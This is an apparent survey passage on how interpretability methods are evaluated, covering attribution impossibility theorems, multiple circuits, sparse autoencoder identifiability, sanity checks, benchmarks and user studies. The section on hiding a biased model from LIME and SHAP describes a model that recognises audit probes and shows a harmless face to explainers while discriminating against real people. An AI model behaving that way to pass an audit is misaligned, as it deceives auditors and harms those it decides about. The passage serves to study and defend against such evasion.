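The proof starts from a game, which specifies the output for every group of features. For a model, the game depends on how one fills in absent features. Sarpong and Commey point out that the interventional and conditional options described earlier generally agree only if the features are independent.

For example, suppose a model returns x₁, and a second feature x₂ always equals x₁. Both average 0, and for one person both are 1. Under the interventional option, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. Under the conditional option, each scores ½, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁, so either feature alone raises the expected output from 0 to 1. Both sets of scores satisfy all four axioms. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for a feature that adds nothing to the game, but x₂ adds something to the conditional game even though the model ignores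 it. A user therefore cannot determine from the axioms which features the model uses.

### When attribution is no better than guessing

Even if researchers agreed on how to define a feature's absence, people still couldn't use attribution scores to answer every question they have about a model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers questions about how a model behaves near one input, such as whether a higher income would improve a particular applicant's chances, or whether the model responds at all to a watermark on an X-ray.

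Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline. When a model is a sum of functions of single features, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

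A model with one feature, income, is enough to show the problem. An applicant earns $40,000, and the baseline is someone who earns $20,000. A complete method must give income a score equal to the difference between the two people's chances of approval.

| Model | Approval at $20,000 | Approval at $40,000 | Approval at $42,000 | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 55% | +20 points |
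| 2 | 30% | 50% | 45% | +20 points |
| 3 | 70% | 50% | 55% | −20 points |

Income gets the same score in models 1 and 2, but a small raise helps the applicant under model 1 and hurts under model 2. Income can also get opposite scores in models 1 and 3 even when they behave identically around $40,000. Linearity extends the example to models with many inputs. If such a model uses only income, income gets the same score as it does here.

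Suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether more income helps or hurts. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the worst success rate among models where it helps and the worst success rate among models where it hurts add up to at most 1, which is what tossing a coin achieves. The proof makes two main assumptions. The feature must vary continuously, with part of the baseline outside the range in question, and the models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet these conditions.

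The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose behaviour most attribution methods identify correctly. It also does not cover plain gradients, which give the correct result if the change in the feature is small enough. LIME is not covered either, though this does not show that LIME is reliable.

A defender of SHAP can reply that its scores have a different purpose, which is to divide the difference between this applicant's output and the baseline's among the features. For that purpose, the +20 in the table is correct for both model 1 and model 2. This is a fair defence of the method, but not of how people often use it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. A score near zero does not generally justify that conclusion.

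Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and answering it directly by running the model on many altered inputs. For example, one can test whether a model responds to a watermark by trying random values for the watermark's pixels. Any change in the output proves that the model responds. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate, each further run also reduces the chance of missing a real effect. In their example with ten pixels, about 20,000 runs detect an effect more than 90% of the time. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features, so the approach suits narrow questions.

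Another theorem covers every method of ranking features by overall importance, whether or not it is complete and linear. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that a ranking cannot always be faithful to the model, stable when someone retrains the model, and free of ties. Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio are so closely correlated that the random seed used in training determines which one the model relies on more. A faithful ranking without ties must then change with the seed, so it cannot be stable. The proof takes four lines, and the authors checked it in the proof-checking language Lean.

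They suggest averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when the data cannot separate two features. They also stress that SHAP calculates the Shapley values correctly for each model. Averaging makes sense for someone studying what generally predicts default, but it is less useful to a rejected applicant, who needs to know about the one model that made the decision.

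### Many circuits for one behaviour

Researchers who find a circuit often describe it as the circuit responsible for a behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough that they could check every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "either input, but not both" or "the left input without the right, or the right without the left".

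They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. On average, the activations in each circuit were consistent with about 536 ways of assigning logic gates to its neurons. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons where swapping activations between inputs had exactly the effect that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

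These totals exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. More seriously, two different algorithms passed the test perfectly. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced this number. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones. All these networks are tiny compared with language models, so the results may not carry over, but no one has yet shown that the problem disappears at scale.

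One reply is that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that assume different entities but make identical predictions. This reply works well for an engineer who wants to change an output, but less well for an auditor, because two explanations that fit every tested input may disagree about an untested one.

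The tests also depend on how researchers translate activations into the variables of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, such as that different inputs produce different activations. They then perfectly matched language models with random parameters to an algorithm for working out which of two people in a sentence received something. Untrained models cannot do this task, so the translation must have supplied the computation.

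Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear translations. This assumes that networks store information linearly, but there is evidence that they do not always do so. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complex a translation to allow.

#### Certified circuits

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, set stricter conditions for a circuit. Its output had to stay close to the full model's output for every input in a continuous region, and for every set of values that the rest of the network could take on inputs from such a region. They used verification software, which proves that no exception exists instead of checking a sample.

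| Image dataset | Sampled circuits that passed the check over all inputs in the region | Average time to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits passed and were only slightly larger. However, the ordinary sampling method took less than a second, and current verification software cannot handle the largest models.

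A certificate does not guarantee that a circuit is unique either. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network with inputs x₁ and x₂ that combines six parts by XOR. One part outputs x₂, two output x₁, two output x₁ XOR x₂, and one always outputs 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x₂. The part that outputs x₂ is therefore a circuit that matches the network on every possible input. One x₁ part and one x₁ XOR x₂ part together form another, which shares no parts with the first and from which neither part can be removed.

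### Can a sparse autoencoder find the true features?

If the superposition hypothesis is right and each activation is a mixture of a few true features, an SAE can recover those features only if the activations determine them. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) applies a classical mathematical condition to SAEs: a description with at most m active features is unique if every set of 2m directions in the dictionary is linearly independent. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, any two are independent but all three are not, so the condition guarantees a unique description only when one feature is active.

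An SAE also has to learn the dictionary. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless these are extremely sparse. With the same three directions and true values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, even an SAE with the right dictionary gives 0.3, 0 and 0, missing two of the features. If two features almost never occur together, the true features are the unique best solution. This uniqueness result is for a simplified SAE that uses the same weights to encode and decode and has exactly as many dictionary entries as true features.

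Without those restrictions, the result can fail. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that SAEs and transcoders with separate encoders and decoders can reach practically zero reconstruction error without recovering a single true feature. For example, if two features never occur together, one entry could respond to both and another to only one, and a suitable decoder could still rebuild each feature exactly. Tang and colleagues propose fixing some entries to known directions, which helps if researchers already know some of the features. Features that always occur together are a harder case because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, reconstruction alone gives no reason to separate them.

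In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) designed a training algorithm that adjusts how easily each dictionary entry activates, and proved that it recovers every true feature if the data follow their statistical model. A version of it also learned more consistent features than a standard method on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. But nobody knows whether real activations follow the statistical model. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) therefore studies what the best dictionaries look like when the data do not fit such assumptions.

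Researchers can't check a dictionary against the true features of a real model, but they can check whether two training runs agree. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that two SAEs can activate different features for the same input even if their dictionaries are identical. They also proved that two runs will nearly agree if reconstruction is accurate, features that occur together point in sufficiently different directions, and the combinations of features are varied enough. They then modified a standard SAE to meet these conditions more closely, adding one change at a time. The table shows the average overlap between the features that two runs activated for the same input.

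| Version of the SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M (language) | DINOv2 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11% | 40% | 52% |
| Allows negative values | 49% | 63% | 52% |
| Also penalises similar directions | 49% | 53% | 59% |
| Also has a more powerful encoder | 99.7% | 38% | 36% |

The full set of changes worked almost perfectly on artificial data but gave the lowest agreement between runs on real models, even though it also gave the most accurate reconstructions. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. Disagreement between runs matters most to researchers who want to know which concepts a model uses, and less to those who only want to detect a known concept, because all four versions did this with about 91% accuracy on Pythia.

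### What needs measurement

A proof that misleading models exist does not show how often training produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for curves of the form axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time under certain conditions. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attribution scores to predict how the output would respond to changes in a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image test was harsh because it treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas people usually read a saliency map by region.

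Proofs are most useful for ruling out a general guarantee or certifying a precise property of one model. Both require an exact statement of what the explanation should achieve. Moshkovitz and colleagues found such a statement in only 11% of the papers they examined. Even with one, researchers still have to test whether real activations are as sparse as a recovery theorem assumes, and whether the explanation helps people do their work.

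## Computational tests of explanation methods

Researchers don't know the correct feature scores for a real neural network, so they cannot directly mark an explanation right or wrong. Computational tests instead check for a result that should follow if the explanation is faithful. For example, an explanation of a model should change when researchers replace the model. These tests need no human participants, but later researchers found serious flaws in most of the popular ones.

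### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps for an image classifier, Inception v3, by replacing its trained parameters with random numbers. They started at the output and worked back towards the input in 17 stages. At each stage they made a new map and measured its similarity to the original.

Plain gradients and GradCAM, which makes coarse heat maps from one of the network's last layers, changed a great deal. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same picture throughout. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits. If a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained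 on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

Such maps had looked convincing partly because they outlined the objects in a picture, and the outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the label "bird". An edge detector, a standard image-processing tool, produces similar outlines without using any model.

For integrated gradients, the result depended on the measure of similarity. With a black baseline, black pixels always score zero, so the shape of the input remains visible whatever the model does. The bird could still be seen after several stages of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs of the scores became arbitrary, and the ranking by signed score lost its resemblance to the original almost immediately.

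The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet, but it is not a sufficient one. A program that ignored the network and drew new random noise each time would pass easily, because two pictures of random noise don't resemble each other. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that uncorrelated noise scores close to the best possible result on a standard measure of image similarity. Gradient maps tend to be noisy, which gives them an unfair advantage.

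Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when the later layers are randomized. If a network's early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, for example, the later layers cannot use the lake, whether their parameters are trained or random, so a faithful map must score it zero in both cases. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of pictures with blurred copies and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain and integrated gradients. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result of the randomization test also depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passed on images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label.

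The test can therefore identify methods whose maps hardly depend on what the network has learned, but how much the maps change is a poor basis for ranking the methods that pass. Even when a method fails, the result needs to be checked on more than one task.

### Deleting features and retraining

Another common test deletes the features with the highest scores. A researcher replaces the top 10% of pixels with the average colour, then the top 30%, and so on, and plots the model's accuracy as a deletion curve. If the scores are right, the accuracy should fall steeply.

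The network never saw pictures full of flat-coloured holes in training, so it may fail on them whichever pixels are missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using ResNet-50, which labelled 76.7% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Lost information therefore explained only about 13 points of the 76-point fall, and the unfamiliarity of the altered pictures explained the rest.

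Their solution, called "remove and retrain" or ROAR, works as follows:

1. Score every pixel of every training and test image with the method under test.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on each altered dataset.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after random deletion.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random deletion on any of three image datasets, and no better than an edge detector. The same methods had appeared to work when the model was not retrained. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of 15 noisy copies of an image, did not help. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random deletion, one that squares the scores before averaging them and one that takes their variance.

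ROAR's main weakness is that it tests a retrained model, which may use different features from the original. If two features carry the same information and the original model uses only one, deleting that one and retraining will not lower the accuracy, because the new model can switch to the other. The test would then penalise a correct explanation. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged the problem and deleted different proportions of the features to look for sudden drops in accuracy. This redundancy is common in photographs, where neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

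*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that ROAR also favors maps that highlight contiguous regions over maps that highlight scattered pixels. Song and colleagues compared two kinds of random deletion on pictures of birds, neither of which used any information about the model. A retrained network had 71% accuracy after half the pixels were deleted one by one, but 28% after a single rectangle of the same area was deleted, and ROAR scores lower accuracy as better. They then blurred the maps produced by real explanation methods. The average ROAR result improved in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring cannot add information about the model.

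They also constructed a case in which a useless explanation scores better than an accurate one. The input is two coin flips, and the first is the correct label. If a model relies on the second coin, an accurate explanation would delete that coin, and a new model could still predict the label from the first. A map that always deletes the first coin, whatever the model does, gets a perfect result but contains no information about the model. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two successful variants tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels, so some of that success may have come from the shape of the maps.

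### The disagreement problem

Researchers can also compare explanation methods with one another. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) ran LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on four datasets. They chose their measures of disagreement after interviewing 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction.

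Suppose one method ranks a loan applicant's top three features as income, debts and age, and another ranks them as debts, income and savings. Their feature agreement is two-thirds, because they share two of the three features. Their rank agreement is zero, because no feature has the same position in both lists.

For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For a network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally greater with more features. Compared with logistic regression, a much simpler model, a neural network produced similar or greater disagreement. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when they scored the same patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients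 and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

A low agreement score does not show that either method is wrong. For a linear model, a plain gradient returns each feature's weight, while integrated gradients returns the weight multiplied by the feature's difference from the baseline. Both are correct, but they can rank the features completely differently. Krishna and colleagues found that plain gradients usually agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients with gradients multiplied by the input, which suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things.

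Practitioners who have to choose between conflicting explanations have little to guide them. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners such explanations and asked how they would resolve the conflicts. In 86% of the answers, they described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide. They clearly favoured KernelSHAP, although the experiment gave no evidence that it was more faithful than the other methods.

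### Hiding a biased model from LIME and SHAP

LIME and KernelSHAP learn about a model by running it on altered copies of an input, and many of these copies do not look like real data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest company could exploit this to get a discriminatory model past an auditor. The company deploys a model e that behaves in two ways:

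e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is the discriminatory model and ψ is a harmless one that uses an irrelevant feature. Slack and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to distinguish real records from altered ones. Real applicants receive biased decisions from f, but the explanation method mostly receives outputs from ψ.

The model f was designed to be as biased as possible, so it used only one sensitive feature. The table shows how often the attack removed that feature from first place in the explanation when ψ used a single feature. The last column shows how often the model built to fool SHAP made the same prediction as f on real records.

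| Dataset | Sensitive feature | LIME misled | SHAP misled | SHAP attack agreed with f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (defendants) | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models built to fool LIME agreed with f on every real record. SHAP was harder to fool than LIME because it fills in missing features with values from the data, so its altered records look more realistic. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) describes a defence that detects suspicious behaviour on unusual inputs and corrects the explanation. The defence reduced the effect of the attack on several datasets, and SHAP was easier to protect than LIME.

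This experiment shows that a clean LIME or SHAP explanation does not prove a model is fair when the company being audited controls the model. It does not show that the two methods mislead people about honestly built models, but even those may behave erratically on records unlike their training data, and LIME would mix that behaviour into its scores. An auditor could have caught the extreme models in the experiment without any explanation method, by tabulating their decisions on real records by race or gender.

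### Data with known answers

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by creating data for which they know, or can measure, how much each part of the input matters. One such dataset, FunnyBirds, contains artificial pictures of birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. Researchers measure the importance of the wings, for example, by how much the model's output drops when the same bird is drawn without them. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures are similar to those the network was trained on.

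Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended this idea to silhouettes of the birds, time series that trace their outlines, and tables of numbers. They tested nine explanation methods. For five of these, the table gives the average similarity between the explanation and the measured importance, where 1 is a perfect match.

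| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| RISE (random masking) | 0.34 | 0.52 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
| Plain gradients | 0.38 | not tested | 0.98 |

No method did well on every kind of data. On silhouettes, LIME separated the bird from the background well but was poor at identifying which parts of the bird mattered.

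The 0.98 for plain gradients is less impressive than it looks, because even a benchmark with known answers depends on how its designers define importance. For tabular data, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues defined a feature's importance as the change in output when the feature drops by one of 100 small steps, which is almost exactly what a gradient measures. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP instead compare the input with a distant baseline of zero, so they scored lower for measuring something different. KernelSHAP also had only 25 samples per silhouette, which may have lowered its score there.

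It is easy to check whether a counterfactual changes the model's output, but harder to combine the other criteria for a good counterfactual. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* notes that the closest counterfactual may alter many features or describe an implausible person, and that researchers who propose new methods generally show an advantage on the measures they selected. It also describes experiments by Guidotti in which rule-based explanations omitted relevant features as the number of features grew.

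### Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

Researchers scored sparse autoencoders (SAEs) numerically from the beginning, but mainly on reconstruction and sparsity. Neither score shows whether an SAE is useful. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example in which an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active feature, by storing each activation as its own entry.

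Even the usual measure of reconstruction can flatter an SAE. It is

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the language model's normal prediction error, H* is its error when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace the activation. If H is 2, H₀ is 10 and H* is 2.4, the score is 0.95. That sounds excellent, but the model's error has risen by a fifth. The score is high mostly because zeros do so much damage.

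SAEBench has eight measures. One tests whether researchers can change a single fact in a model without disturbing others. They transfer some internal features from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. Another measure starts with a classifier that should recognise professions but has also learned to rely on gender. Researchers switch off a few internal features related to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions.

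Karvonen and colleagues ran the benchmark on more than 200 SAEs of seven types, trained on the small language models Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. SAEs with better reconstruction did not reliably score better on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, were slightly worse than other types at reconstruction but best on five of the eight measures at typical levels of sparsity. Their advantage in separating concepts grew with dictionary size. Simpler baselines beat SAEs on several tasks.

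*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) was designed mainly to compare methods with baselines. It used 500 concepts at each of four places inside two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text and whether it could steer the model to write about the concept. A language model rated the steered texts from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent text that ignored the instruction scored 0.

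Asking the model to include the concept steered it best, followed by fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's parameters. One of the simplest methods was among the best at detection. It subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, and uses the difference as the concept's direction. SAEs did worse than this method at both steering and detection.

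SAEs were at a disadvantage because they learn features without labels, while the simple methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept. This matters little when researchers know what they are looking for, since a language model wrote those examples for less than a cent per concept. It matters more when they want to discover concepts nobody has thought of, which AxBench does not test.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) compared methods on four tasks and five language models. One part tested how well methods find the circuit behind a behaviour, and the other how well they find where a model stores an intermediate quantity. In the second part, a method trained with knowledge of the quantity did best, and SAE features did no better than the raw activation values.

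Google DeepMind's interpretability team obtained a similar result in 2025 on a practical task, detecting harmful requests from users. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, was almost perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. Classifiers that used a small number of SAE features did clearly worse on unfamiliar requests. Training the SAEs on conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it. The team had built some of the most widely used SAEs itself, so the result is unlikely to reflect a bias against them.

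### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

Heap and colleagues (2025) adapted the randomisation test to SAEs by training them on untrained transformers with random parameters. Automatic interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model can describe a feature and then predict where it is active, were similar to those for trained transformers.

This is probably because a random network still turns the same word into a similar activation each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "Paris", and a language model can describe it correctly, even though the network has learned nothing about Paris. A high interpretability score shows that the description matches the feature's activity, but researchers need to compare it with the score for an untrained network to know how much of it comes from training. The features of a trained model may still be meaningful, and researchers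 can test them by changing them and observing the output.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises the SAE instead of the language model. In two of its baselines, either the encoder or the decoder keeps its random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns. Classifiers using the five most relevant features for a concept performed within 3 to 8% as well with these half-random SAEs as with fully trained ones. A third baseline, which allowed small adjustments to the random decoder, matched and sometimes beat a standard SAE at preserving the language model's predictions. Good scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found directions the language model uses.

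SAEs that perform similarly do not necessarily contain the same features. Nelson and colleagues' comparison of training runs suggested this, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reaches the same conclusion.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underestimated how well SAEs can steer models. AxBench used existing automatic labels for the features, and a feature with a misleading label would steer the model towards the wrong concept. When they used labelled data to select and name the features instead, their SAEs performed almost as well on AxBench as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning. They also found that an SAE may not need to be very sparse to steer well.

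The result suggests that poor selection and labelling caused much of the original failure. It also removes part of the reason for using an SAE, which was to avoid labelled data. Prompting had beaten fine-tuning in the original comparison, so coming close to LoRA does not make SAEs the best way to steer a model.

### How quickly the controls arrived

Gradient-based saliency maps appeared in 2013, and Adebayo and colleagues published their randomisation test five years later. SAEs for language models became popular in 2023, and by early 2025 researchers had compared them with prompts, probes and random networks. Natural language autoencoders were tested even sooner. Their developers' first paper reported the rate of false claims, and Lek and colleagues tested the method independently within the same year.

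The gain in speed is smaller when measured from other methods. Hooker and colleagues tested integrated gradients only a year after its publication, and Slack and colleagues attacked LIME three years after its publication. Researchers now also share the objects they test, which is a clearer improvement. Anyone with a new type of SAE can train it on the same Gemma model as its competitors and run the same eight measures. Feature attribution has no comparable setup that is generally accepted. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a 2026 review by Dembinsky and colleagues that found more than 400 measures for evaluating explanations, and they add that studies of these measures found many to be unreliable.

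Researchers still tend to publish attractive examples before systematic evidence. Anthropic's published attribution graphs came from the minority of prompts on which the method gave satisfying results, and Cammarata's essay on neurons reached a wide audience a month before Goodfire's systematic tests. Many groups also spent more than a year improving SAE reconstruction scores, which turned out to be a poor guide to usefulness, before the SAE benchmarks appeared. However, researchers corrected the early enthusiasm for SAEs faster than the enthusiasm for saliency maps, largely because they compared SAEs with simpler alternatives on practical tasks.

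## Experiments with people who use explanations

Computational tests leave open whether explanations help the people who read them. Most experiments on that question follow one of three designs.

In a prediction test, such as forward simulation, participants predict the model's output. In a decision test, they do a task, such as judging whether a borrower will repay a loan, and researchers compare how often they are right with and without explanations. In a rating study, participants rate how much they trust the system or how satisfied they are with its explanations.

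Many studies rely on ratings, which are easy to collect. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (Haque, Islam and Mikalef, 2022) sorted the effects from 58 studies of end users into trust, transparency, understandability, usability and fairness, which are largely matters of perception. But someone can be pleased with an explanation and still misunderstand the model.

### Predicting what a model will do

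Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, corrected several flaws in earlier prediction tests. Some researchers had asked participants to predict the output for the same input that the explanation described. Since a LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability, participants could read off the answer. They could also do well by guessing the true label, because models are usually right. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on different inputs, half of which the model got wrong.

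Their main test had four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs.
2. They predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

In a second test, participants saw an input, the model's output and an altered version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the altered version, first without an explanation and then with one.

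Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics made 2,166 predictions of two models' outputs. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The experiment tested five kinds of explanation. LIME raised the accuracy of participants' predictions about the income model by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71%. Prototype explanations, which show similar training examples, raised accuracy on altered inputs by almost 10 points, from about 63%.

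These two were the only clear improvements among 20 comparisons. They are tentative, because about one in 20 comparisons would pass the usual significance threshold by luck. The margins of error were also around nine points or more, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

An accurate explanation can be useless for predicting a model's output. In one example, the model had classified a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive. A method called Anchor, which looks for a rule that keeps the output the same, produced the rule that the review must contain the word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced that word with "teary", among other changes, so the rule no longer applied and participants could not use it to predict the new output.

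Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. They found no evidence that people predicted the model's outputs better after explanations they rated highly. A combination of four methods got the second-highest rating on the income data (5.1) but improved predictions there by only 0.3 points.

### A readable model and its mistakes

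*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on whether people make better decisions with a model they can read. The participants were 3,800 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. They estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, but the model used either two features or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden.

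In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at predicting its outputs, but they did not follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following the predictions would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high gave the same result.

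The likely reason is that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated the prices before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than those who saw them in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights.

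This is some evidence against Rudin's argument that people can catch errors more easily when a model is simple enough to read, since the two-feature model was about as simple as a model can be. But it comes from lay people and one extreme apartment, and a short warning mostly fixed the problem. A designer could reasonably keep the readable model and add the warning.

### Deciding together with an AI

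Many early decision tests made explanations look more useful than they were. In one test of recognising fake reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, compared with 75% for people who had the AI's help, with explanations, and 87% for the AI alone. The help improved people's accuracy, but they would have done better to leave the task to the AI.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Crowd workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test, with about 100 workers in each group. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as words that LIME had highlighted in the review.

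On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw LIME's highlights were right 88% of the time. The explanations brought no clear improvement on the other tasks either. Explanations written by an expert did no better, although participants liked them. In the beer group, 70% of people who saw the expert's explanations found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the recommendation and confidence.

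The averages combine two opposite effects. Explanations of the AI's preferred answer tended to improve decisions when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the explanations made decisions worse on beer reviews and law questions. Researchers call this over-reliance, which means accepting advice that should have been rejected. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there themselves.

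Bansal and colleagues tried to reduce over-reliance on the AI by also showing evidence for its second most likely answer when it was unsure. Participants then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, which helps only if they can find the right answer, but their overall accuracy did not clearly improve.

### Believing labels on pictures

*HIVE* (2021) reports 19 small studies of visual explanations, each with 50 crowd workers. In one task, participants saw a picture of a bird and an explanation of a model's prediction, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the names of the species so that participants had to use the explanation.

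| Method | Right predictions that participants believed | Wrong predictions that participants believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM (heat map) | 72% | 67% | 5 points |
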